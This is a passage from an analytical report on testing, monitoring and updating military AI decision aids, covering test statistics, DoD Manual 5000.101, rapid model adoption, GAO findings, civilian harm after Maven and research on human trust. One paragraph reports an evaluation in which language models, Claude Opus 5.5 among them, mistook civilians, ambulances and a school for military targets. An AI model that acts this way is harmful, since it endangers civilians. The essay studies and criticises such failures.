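Testers have to set the size of the test in advance. A team might start with 5,650 vehicles, see one mistake, and then add 3,300 more to reach the size that allows one. An aid with an error rate exactly at the limit would pass this two-step test 7.6% of the time, so the team could no longer claim 95% confidence.

By the same calculation, testers need only 59 launchers with no misses, or 93 with one miss, to show that the aid finds at least 95% of launchers. But launchers are hard to photograph. A test set with 5,650 other vehicles in the true ratio would include only about 28 launchers, so testers have to find more and measure the two rates separately. They can then calculate precision for the true ratio.

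These numbers hold only if the cases are independent, meaning that a mistake on one does not make a mistake on another more likely. Near-duplicate images are not independent. Suppose a drone films 50 trucks and the testers take 113 frames of each, for a total of 5,650 images. If the aid correctly ignores a truck in one frame, it will almost certainly ignore it in the next. The test effectively has only 50 cases, and making no mistakes on them shows only that the false-positive rate is below about 6%, which is more than 100 times the limit.

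When images are similar but not identical, a common approximation is

independent cases ≈ *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*),

where *m* is the number of images per truck and *r* is the correlation between results for the same truck, from 0 to 1. With ten images of each of 565 trucks and a correlation of 0.5, the 5,650 images count as about 1,030.

Images of different trucks can also be near-duplicates. If they all come from one depot on one morning, they share the same sand, sun angle and haze, and a fault caused by low sun would affect all of them or none. Testers should therefore spread the images over many places and days, and count places and days as well as vehicles.

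This covers only one set of conditions. Under the hypothetical limits given earlier for desert, woodland, snow and towns, even the smallest tests need about 26,600 independent vehicles in total. More than half of these are for towns, where the limit on false marks is strictest.

### The four datasets in Manual 5000.101

Developers can also make a test meaningless by accident. If they build 20 versions of an aid, each exactly at the limit, and test each on a fresh set of 5,650 vehicles, there is a 64% chance that at least one version makes no mistakes. They would then choose that version and report a perfect score. If they reuse the same set for every version, they can also adjust the aid until it handles those particular images.

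The main American safeguard against this is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024. It covers operational testing, in which testers judge how well a system works in realistic conditions with the people who will use it. Under the manual, a programme needs four datasets:

- **Training data** teach the model. They may be real or synthetic, and nobody may use them to evaluate operational performance.
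- **Validation data** come from the same population. Developers use them to check how well the model is learning and to adjust hyperparameters, the settings that control training.
- **Test data** may also come from that population. They measure the finished model's capabilities and limits, and developers and testers share them so that both evaluate the model in the same way.
- **Independent test data** have no item in common with the other three, and the testers do not share them with the developers. They must represent real operations, allow for faulty inputs, and include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

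For the launcher search, a developer might train the model on images from three deserts, adjust it on other images from the same deserts, and report results on a third batch. The independent set could come from a fourth desert in a different season, and include some blurred images and a few vehicle types absent from the developer's images.

A trusted agent, chosen with the testing organizations, helps build and maintain the test data. The testers get access to the developer's training data so they can find near-duplicates. Two consecutive frames of the same truck, for example, are different items, so one could end up in the training data and the other in the test data. The Pentagon also expects the independent test set to grow over time, which is important because developers learn something about the set from every failure report, even if they never see an image.

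### Guidance for language models

Manual 5000.101 does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI". The Pentagon plans to add them when test procedures mature. The manual's rules mainly concern supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples and a tester can compare each answer with a correct one. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to make a series of choices, and whether one choice was right may depend on what happens later. When a language model is asked for a plan, many answers are acceptable, so a tester has no single correct answer for comparison.

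The manual therefore covers the image classifier in the launcher search, but not a language model that answers officers' questions about the marks. The department's general rules for operational tests still apply to acquisition programmes that include such a model, but the programme office has to devise its own test method.

As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have replaced the manual. Its 2025 guidebook supplements the manual for developmental testing, which is done to find faults while a system is still being built, but the Pentagon again left generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions.

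In October 2026 the Pentagon issued purchasing guidance that tells contracting officials how to write the administration's "unbiased AI" principles into contracts for language models. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*, models should put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty, and contractors have 15 business days to respond to a notice about an output that may break the rules. Officials may ask vendors for their evaluations, but these are not operational tests. The response period is also long for an aid that issues a list of marks every two hours.

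A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars. Kane and Chaudhry note that the memorandum did not assign the work to an office or direct funding to it.

The most promising step is technical. In March 2026 the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an evaluation harness, software that connects to any vendor's model, runs tests and reports the scores. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* describes the plan, called Mystic Depot. The tests would break each mission into measurable tasks, resist attempts to game them, and show whether people and AI together do better than either alone. This is close to what the launcher search needs, but it is still only a request for proposals.

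In the meantime, a programme office can gather its own evidence. The statistics for trucks also apply to factual questions about the marks, so answering 300 independent questions without an error would put the error rate below about 1%, though ten wordings of the same question count as roughly one question.

### What an update does to old evidence

When developers retrain the image classifier, the 5,650 clean results from the old version can't guarantee how the new one will perform. The new version may be better on average but worse on cranes. Even a small change, such as compressing the model to fit a drone's computer, may lead to different mistakes.

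The assurance case shows which evidence an update affects. Retraining invalidates the evidence on error rates and confidence, but the timed trial with analysts remains valid as long as the new version produces about as many marks and the screen stays the same. A new screen does not change the error rates but requires a new trial. Under Manual 5000.101, programme managers must set the criteria for new tests in advance, and testers must plan for changes such as a new sensor, data feed or threat.

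A regression test checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. The tester runs the new version on all the old cases and compares the results one by one. Suppose the old version found 950 of the 1,000 launchers in the stored test cases and the new one finds 960. The new version may have found 35 launchers that the old one missed, but lost 25 that the old one found. If those 25 all stood on pale sand, a unit in the desert is worse off even though the total has risen. The requirement should therefore limit new failures both in total and within each condition.

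Regression tests use familiar cases, so they can't reveal a new kind of mistake. Differential testing can help. Engineers run the old and new versions on the same images and look at the cases where they disagree. Suppose they run both on 100,000 unlabelled vehicles from recent searches, and the new version marks 12 that the old one did not. People then need to examine only those 12. If ten are trucks, the update has added about 0.01 percentage points to the false-positive rate, which would put an aid that was exactly at the limit over it. The method cannot detect mistakes that both versions make.

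After release, an armed force can combine the records of every unit that uses the aid and compare the aids' outputs with what turned out to be true. This fleet monitoring differs from a runtime monitor, which checks one aid for signs of trouble. At the limit, one search produces about five false marks. If a unit raises an alarm whenever it finds 12 or more, fewer than 1% of searches would trigger it by chance, but the unit would notice a doubling of the true rate only 37% of the time. If ten units pooled one search each and set the alarm at 72 false marks, their chance of a false alarm would be about the same, and they would almost always notice the doubling.

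Finding out what was true is the hard part of monitoring the aid. Analysts discover some false marks and reject them, but any false mark they accept is recorded as correct. Missed launchers are even harder to identify, but if one turns up later, perhaps because it fires, investigators can check the stored images to see whether the aid failed to mark it. A programme should fund this work as part of the aid, because otherwise the monitoring will include only errors that somebody has already caught.

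A unit needs to be able to reverse a faulty update. The Pentagon's testers must support returning to an earlier version or a safer mode, and quickly detecting when field data drift away from the data used in development. An earlier version is safer only if conditions still match those it was tested under. If the enemy has painted its launchers since then, for example, both versions may fail.

### Adopting new models within 30 days

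The 30-day deadline for new models comes from the January 2026 AI strategy of the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary, the strategy puts speed first and calls the deadline "AI model parity". The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads AI adoption in the Pentagon, must make arrangements with vendors to meet the deadline. It must also set measures of how quickly the priority projects deploy their software, and a senior official receives these measures every month. Kane and Chaudhry report that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive testing requirements that are not in statute. Manual 5000.101 is a departmental rule, so the board could presumably waive it.

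There is a good case for fielding new models quickly. An official quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* argued that the department cannot work with models that are months or years old. Models improve quickly, so a force that tests for a year may go to war with a model far behind its enemy's. An older model's mistakes also continue to harm people while testers examine its successor.

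A hypothetical calculation shows what has to be true for speed to pay off. Suppose the current model makes 20 errors a month and the new one would make ten. Five extra months of testing then cost 50 errors. But suppose the new model may have a hidden fault that testing would have found, and that the fault would cause 200 errors in the field before anyone noticed. If the probability of such a fault is *q*, then

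expected change in errors from early release = 200 × *q* − 50.

Early release is better only if *q* is below 25%. If good monitoring cuts the damage from 200 errors to 60, that threshold rises to about 83%. A programme that wants to move fast therefore has a strong reason to invest in monitoring first.

A recent evaluation suggests that hidden faults are plausible. The Bulgarian news report *Цивилни, линейки и училища са военни цели* ("Civilians, ambulances and schools are military targets"), citing Bloomberg, describes how Vals, an independent evaluator in San Francisco, gave models from eight companies simulated targeting tasks. The models regularly mistook civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers for military targets. Many also picked out the school in Minab in satellite images from 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 directed strikes at the school more often than any other model, while OpenAI's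 models were among the best but still made mistakes. Anthropic replied that the evaluation concerned image recognition, not any real operation, and that such uses break its rules. A general-purpose model on its own also differs from a purpose-built aid with trained analysts. Still, the 30-day rule covers models of this kind, and a good score on coding or mathematics would not have revealed the problem.

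Kane and Chaudhry consider the removal of old barriers to adoption overdue, but argue that the Pentagon has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it adopts. In May 2026 it expanded the list of AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in test staff or equipment. They add that operators will avoid a model whose failures nobody has mapped, so skipping tests may slow adoption. The Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects, which suggests that testing rules were not the only cause of delay.

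How long testing must take depends largely on what testers have prepared when a new model arrives. A computer can run an image classifier on stored images of 20,000 vehicles in hours. Collecting and labelling those images takes months, but testers can do that beforehand. The strategy may even help them get the data they need, since the Department of War (2026) ordered its components to deliver up-to-date catalogues of their data within 30 days.

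The new model can also run in shadow mode, in which it searches live images alongside the old one but nobody acts on its marks. Thirty daily searches of the same area would give about 300,000 results. Many would be of the same vehicles and would therefore be far from independent, but they would come from real conditions, and differential testing would pick out the few that people need to check.

With this preparation, 30 days seems reasonable for a new version of an image classifier, and may also be enough for a language model that summarizes documents for readers who check the originals. Thirty days is much harder to defend for a language model that nominates targets, because the Pentagon has not yet published an operational test procedure for one. Without an agreed test, 30 days of testing would produce little evidence for the assurance case.

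Official test policy was not designed for frequent releases either. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared Pentagon policy with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers early and test repeatedly. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, Pentagon policy included some of these practices for software programmes but largely omitted them for the kinds that account for most weapons spending. Some of the changes that would make testing faster would therefore also make it more thorough.

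### What GAO found in ten AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reviews how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. The principles include six tenets from a 2021 memorandum, which the Pentagon later turned into 64 pieces of work. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects included tools for recognizing targets, processing surveillance and supporting tactical decisions.

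Most of the ten officials who answered said their projects had at least begun to apply the tenets. But four said their requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after fielding, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations.

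The answer on monitoring is the most worrying for a decision aid. A team that does not know whether monitoring will happen has probably not designed the logs it needs, and logs are hard to add later. But some of the projects were at an early stage, so a few of these officials may not have reached the question yet. The finding on requirements is harder to interpret, because a requirement can be precise and testable without mentioning any tenet. The six teams that identified risks may be the better ones, since it would be more troubling if a team building a targeting tool had found none.

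The sample is also small, and GAO did not draw it at random. It covers ten projects, while the Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be consistent with anything from about 7% to 65% of all projects.

The staffing figures are firmer because they do not depend on a sample. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, and that its officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. As of April, 29 of the 64 pieces of work were incomplete. A council where the services share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because the division was busy with guidance for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration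 could have eased problems they had during this gap.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both, but had done neither by 22 October. Three people cannot review 378 uses of AI every time a vendor releases a model. The services and their test organizations do most of the testing, so it continues despite the shortage. But with so few staff on the council, two offices with the same problem are less likely to hear about each other's solution.

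### Civilian harm in Somalia after Maven arrived

A test set can measure how often an aid mistakes a truck for a launcher, but a government also needs to know whether using the aid in war harms more or fewer civilians. In November 2026 Airwars, an organization that records civilian harm, tried to answer this for one of Maven's first deployments. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compared the two years before Maven's image recognition reached Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after.

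The method is a simple before-and-after count of alleged American strikes and the minimum number of civilians killed in them. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

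Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the first period had so few strikes that this rise could well be due to chance.

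The comparison cannot show that Maven caused any of this. Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities and dropped the rule that commanders must be nearly certain no civilian would be harmed. Lower-ranking officers could approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each. The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used AI, so Shabibi could not compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, and some of the 153 may not have involved Maven.

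Shabibi's more cautious conclusion is that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm in Somalia, although its advocates say it reduces harm. The data support this conclusion, but they are also consistent with a decision aid that prevented some deaths while looser rules caused many more.

Shabibi also describes one strike in which Maven's role is known. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, the driver, later said he was going home from work with two friends. The attack killed both friends, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. Even if Barakat's account is right, Maven's output was correct, because there was a vehicle. In a test of how well Maven finds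 vehicles, this detection would have counted as a success, but such a test could not support the claim that the people inside were a threat.

The Pentagon could answer the question about Somalia much better than an outside group can. It would need to list every strike, record whether anyone relied on Maven's output for each one, and compare strikes that did and didn't rely on it in the same months and under the same rules. For newer aids, the logs described earlier would supply most of that list, but someone would still have to find out who was killed.

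## What machine properties cannot secure alone

A correct output does not guarantee a good decision. In the raid on al-Baghdadi, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and people then decided to attack it. People can also reject a correct output. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgment. Writers disagree about whether designers can prevent such failures by building trust into the machine.

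### The case for trust by design

In *Trust by Design?*, a brief for the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, Marijan (2025) adapts the idea of "trust by design" from industry. Marijan argues that trust should mean assured reliance, justified by testable properties, enforceable processes and accountable actors. The design therefore covers the organization as well as the software, including training for soldiers, continuous monitoring, and logs that someone reviews after an incident.

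Tate quotes the inventors of a method called "Trust V", who compare trust to quality. They think developers cannot add either one afterwards, so work on trust has to start with the first description of how people will use the system. Tate also quotes CSET researchers who describe efforts to build in trust through features that make a system more transparent, reliable and robust.

There are good reasons to design for trustworthiness from the start. An aid that never recorded the source of its images cannot recover that information after a mistaken strike. A software improvement reaches every user at once, while an armed force has to train each new analyst separately. Tate, who opposes the idea of built-in trust, also argues that the machine's side of the interaction is fixed in its hardware and software, so later changes to training or the interface usually cannot fix a design that people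 cannot work with. No course will teach two analysts to spend three minutes on each mark if the aid gives them 147 marks and four hours.

### Tate's argument against built-in trust

Tate objects that advocates of built-in trust treat several different things as one. The argument has five steps:

1. Several parties have to trust a military system, and each needs something different. A commander needs assurance, and an operator needs to rely on the system appropriately. Congress needs a reason to pay for it, and the public needs to believe that it serves national security within acceptable ethical limits.
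2. These parties find different evidence convincing. An explanation that helps an operator will not generally satisfy a regulator, so transparency cannot produce the right trust in everyone.
3. An operator's trust changes with experience, and with events that have nothing to do with the machine.
4. The operator and the machine work well together only if the operator relies on it in the right cases. Finding an arrangement that achieves this often takes a lot of trial and error with customers and users.
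5. No design choice therefore produces the right trust by itself. A manufacturer can build accuracy into a watch, but developers cannot create appropriate trust "by themselves in their workshop".

Experiments support the general point that people's trust in a system may not reflect its quality. In the MAST study, extra information raised experts' ratings of an aid whose performance hardly changed. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), a paper for military testers, cites a study of simulated emergencies in which people followed robots out of a building after seeing them make serious mistakes. The paper also warns that vendors have an interest in maximizing trust, whether or not the product deserves it.

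### How much trustworthiness the argument leaves

Tate's argument shows that trust cannot be built into a machine, because trust is a state of mind in other people. But the watch keeps accurate time even if its owner never looks at it, and the launcher aid's false-positive rate likewise does not depend on whether anyone consults the aid.

The first two conditions in Tate's definition of trustworthiness are that the aid does its job and avoids harm. Both assume correct use, so engineers can meet them and testers can check them before any operator has formed an opinion of the aid. The third condition is correct use itself, which the designer controls only partly. If an aid produces 53 marks in four hours, analysts can check each one carefully, but they may still approve everything.

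A more serious objection is that even the first two conditions depend on the user and the situation. Razin and Alexander call trustworthiness a property of the system, but say it varies with the user's goals, the environment and the level of risk. They conclude that nobody can test trustworthiness separately from the users. Wood gives the example of a highly lethal drone, which peacekeepers might find untrustworthy but a unit fighting a regular army might find very trustworthy.

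However, the drone hits its targets equally often for both, and only the job differs. A requirement that specifies the use and the conditions already accounts for this difference, so most of the idea of built-in trustworthiness still holds despite Tate's argument.

### Whether reliance on a machine is trust

Some people think that both sides of this dispute are misusing the word "trust". *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, describes their view. In the classical sense, trusting someone means believing in their goodwill as well as their competence, and so risking betrayal. On this view, today's AI systems have no intentions or moral agency, so a person can rely on one but cannot trust it. Similarly, people on a collapsing bridge may feel betrayed by the engineer, but hardly by the bridge. Balis and O'Neill cite the computer scientist Joanna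 Bryson, who goes further and argues that nobody needs to trust AI, since engineers can build it so that people can be held accountable for its failures.

Balis and O'Neill still use the word "trust" for machines, because they think positive expectations of a system's behaviour are enough for trust, whatever its motives or lack of them. Wood takes a middle position, using Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman's distinction between performance trust, which concerns whether something is capable and reliable, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is ethical and sincere. Testing can establish performance trust in a machine. Wood is willing, a little awkwardly, to call a system "ethical" if it holds back when civilians may be near, but doubts that a machine could be sincere.

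This disagreement does not affect a false-positive rate, but it matters more after something goes wrong. If only people can betray trust, an officer who says "I trusted the system" has not yet explained who failed. It may have been the developer who reported the error rate, the official who approved the aid for use in snow, or the officer.

### Users as handlers

Wood proposes that people who work with autonomous or opaque AI should think of themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with combat assault dogs. A handler cannot see into the dog's mind and knows that it may misbehave, but has worked with it long enough to sense when it might. On this view, trust comes more from familiarity than from transparency. Pet owners, for example, often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about why animals behave as they do.

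The handler's work begins while developers are still training the AI. Handlers learn what data it was trained on, watch it make mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they decide whether the law permits its use in the circumstances, and they halt the strike if not. They are responsible for what the system does. Afterwards, they help technicians find faults, and they have a say in retraining.

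Wood acknowledges that the analogy between dogs and AI has limits. A fault in networked software can spread to many weapons at once, whereas a dog's mistake affects only that dog. The causes also differ, since dogs err out of fear or frenzy, while AI errs because of bad data or enemy interference. Soldiers can also become too attached to machines. One bomb-disposal soldier reportedly ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Wood suggests that handlers get to know a particular AI program, which can move to a new machine when the old one is lost.

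Having future users try to break the aid is a good idea and would cost little. The larger proposal fits poorly with how the Pentagon now buys software. An analyst might learn over six months that the launcher aid confuses cranes with launchers when the sun is low. If a new model arrives every month, this knowledge may be out of date before the analyst has finished acquiring it. Maven also has users in every combatant command, most of whom could never attend its training.

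A more practical version would give each unit one or two handlers who work with every new model before their colleagues receive it. The unit should also test the handlers' instincts, for example by showing handlers and newcomers the same 100 marks, ten of them false, and comparing which marks each group doubts.

### Cadets and the public with the same advice

If correct use depends on people, the same advice should lead to different results with different people. Kahn and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

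Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from its wing and tail shape whether an aircraft was their own side's or the enemy's. They then received advice from what they believed was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, and described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. Each person did ten rounds, and the main analysis covers the five easier ones, in which participants could check the answer by eye.

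Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). The cadets had also got 77% of their answers right during practice, against 52% for the public, so they had more right answers that wrong advice could change.

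The cadets also paid attention to the adviser's test record, changing their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not. The public's figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets' response is what a designer would hope for from information about reliability. But the tested adviser was no more likely to be right than the other, so the result does not show that paying attention improved anyone's decisions. The information was also a sentence about testing, which is quite different from a percentage beside each mark.

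Cadets did no better than the public at accepting right advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected it in 44.4% of rounds, against 45.1% for the public, and conclude that whatever protects cadets from following wrong advice does not protect them from rejecting right advice. Both figures are probably too high. The researchers count advice as followed only if the person changed their answer, and their total of 516 cadet rounds is about the number expected if they included every easier round with AI advice. A cadet who kept a right answer after the AI agreed with it would then count as having rejected the advice.

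*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and describes two measures that avoid this problem. *Relative AI reliance* measures how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI is right. *Relative self-reliance* measures how often people keep their own answer when they were right at first and the AI is wrong. A test of the launcher aid should report both.

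The experiment cannot show that military training made the difference. West Point selects its students, 72% of the cadets were men against 43% of the public sample, and the cadets took part three years later, when people had had more time to get used to AI. But the gap between the groups is large enough to matter. If the adjusted rates applied to the launcher search, about 18 of the poorer aid's 100 false marks would get past the public and eight would get past the cadets. Fewer than one of the better aid's five would get past either group. Real analysts would behave differently, not least because they see the mark before forming a view. On these numbers, though, choosing the better aid reduces the errors twentyfold, while choosing the better users roughly halves them.

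### Blame when results come late

Handlers are supposed to learn from an aid's mistakes, but in war those mistakes can be hard to identify. Balis and O'Neill point out that financial traders constantly find out whether their AI was right, while the results of military decisions take longer to appear and depend on many other things.

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this problem with 26 video-game players. They looked at how players of the same game responded to winning and losing, rather than comparing groups of people. Each player fought six seven-minute naval battles, dividing five aircraft between defending a carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend, and another recommended how many should attack. Players had 30 seconds for each decision and saw their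 final result only at the end.

The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players scored best when they held their defenders back and sent them out gradually, but the defence adviser tended to send several at once. After a bad game, many players kept their defence the same and delayed their attack instead, which had less effect on the score. Changes in attack timing were significantly related to the previous result (p = 0.002). In the researchers' model, changes after a bad game were about 5.5 times as common among players who had attacked early as among those who had attacked late. They mention no adjustment for how many players had used each timing, so this ratio may exaggerate the effect. Heavy losses also made players more cautious overall, a moderate effect (r = 0.30, p = 0.043), while small losses had no clear effect.

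Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the wrong adviser. That is plausible, but they inferred the blame from how people played and did not analyse the players' questionnaire answers. The advisers' quality also varied between games, and the "best" strategy is only the one that scored highest.

An officer could easily make the same mistake in the launcher search. Suppose the aid marks a launcher correctly, a second program recommends a slow weapon, and the launcher drives away before the strike. An officer who hears only that the strike hit an empty field may stop trusting the aid's marks. The logs would show that the delay was to blame, but somebody has to read them and tell the officer.

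### Sorting the requirements

A useful way to sort the requirements is to ask what each would achieve if everyone ignored it during the mission.

The machine can meet some requirements alone. The software makes provenance records whether or not anyone looks at them, and an investigator can use them a year later. The software can also act on these records by withholding any mark based on an image more than an hour old. Limits on false marks also hold without the user's help.

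Testers can check a confidence display's calibration without a user, but even if it is perfectly calibrated, a 0.6 beside a mark prevents a mistake only if an analyst looks at that mark again. Raees and Papangelis list showing the AI's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance. They cite only one study for this, and 20 of their 22 experiments used novices, so trained analysts may do better. Explanations and warnings also depend on how the user responds, and experiments on explanations have been similarly disappointing. The requirement for each of these features should include a test with trained users.

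Other requirements are decisions that neither the machine nor the analyst can make. If the commander orders a second search in the same shift, the analysts have two minutes and 16 seconds to check each of 106 marks, even though the aid still passes every test. Only the organization can give the analysts more time or the authority to refuse the order.

According to Razin and Alexander, the operators in the two Patriot shootdowns had the time and the means to examine the tracks and stop the engagements, but the Army had trained them to trust the system instead of questioning it. Marijan proposes a "human agency impact assessment" for any AI that influences the use of force, which would cover workload and who has the authority to intervene or abort.

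Most properties need something from all three:

| Property | The machine can meet alone | Needs a trained user | Belongs to the organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Limits on missed launchers and false marks | Noticing that an area is outside the stated conditions | Keeping the aid out of such areas |
| Confidence | Figures that match the share of correct marks | A second look at doubtful marks | The probability at which a commander may act |
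| Error reports | Detecting a fault and listing the affected marks | Stopping work on those marks | Someone on duty who can recall them |
| Provenance | The time and source of every image | Seeing that two detectors used the same image | An investigation after a mistaken strike |
| Explanation | Citing the feature that produced the mark | Comparing that feature with the picture | Enough time for each mark |

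Software can help enforce the last column too. It could, for instance, refuse to release more than 80 marks per shift to two analysts. This is worth doing because a commander would then have to change a setting, and leave a record, to rush them. But somebody still has to choose the number and resist pressure to raise it. Software could also hold every mark on the screen for three minutes, but it cannot make an analyst look at it.

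The analysts' authority to refuse the aid's marks is harder to build in, but an armed force can test it. During an exercise, the organizers could secretly feed the aid bad images, wait for the analysts to reject most of the marks, and see whether the commander accepts the delay.
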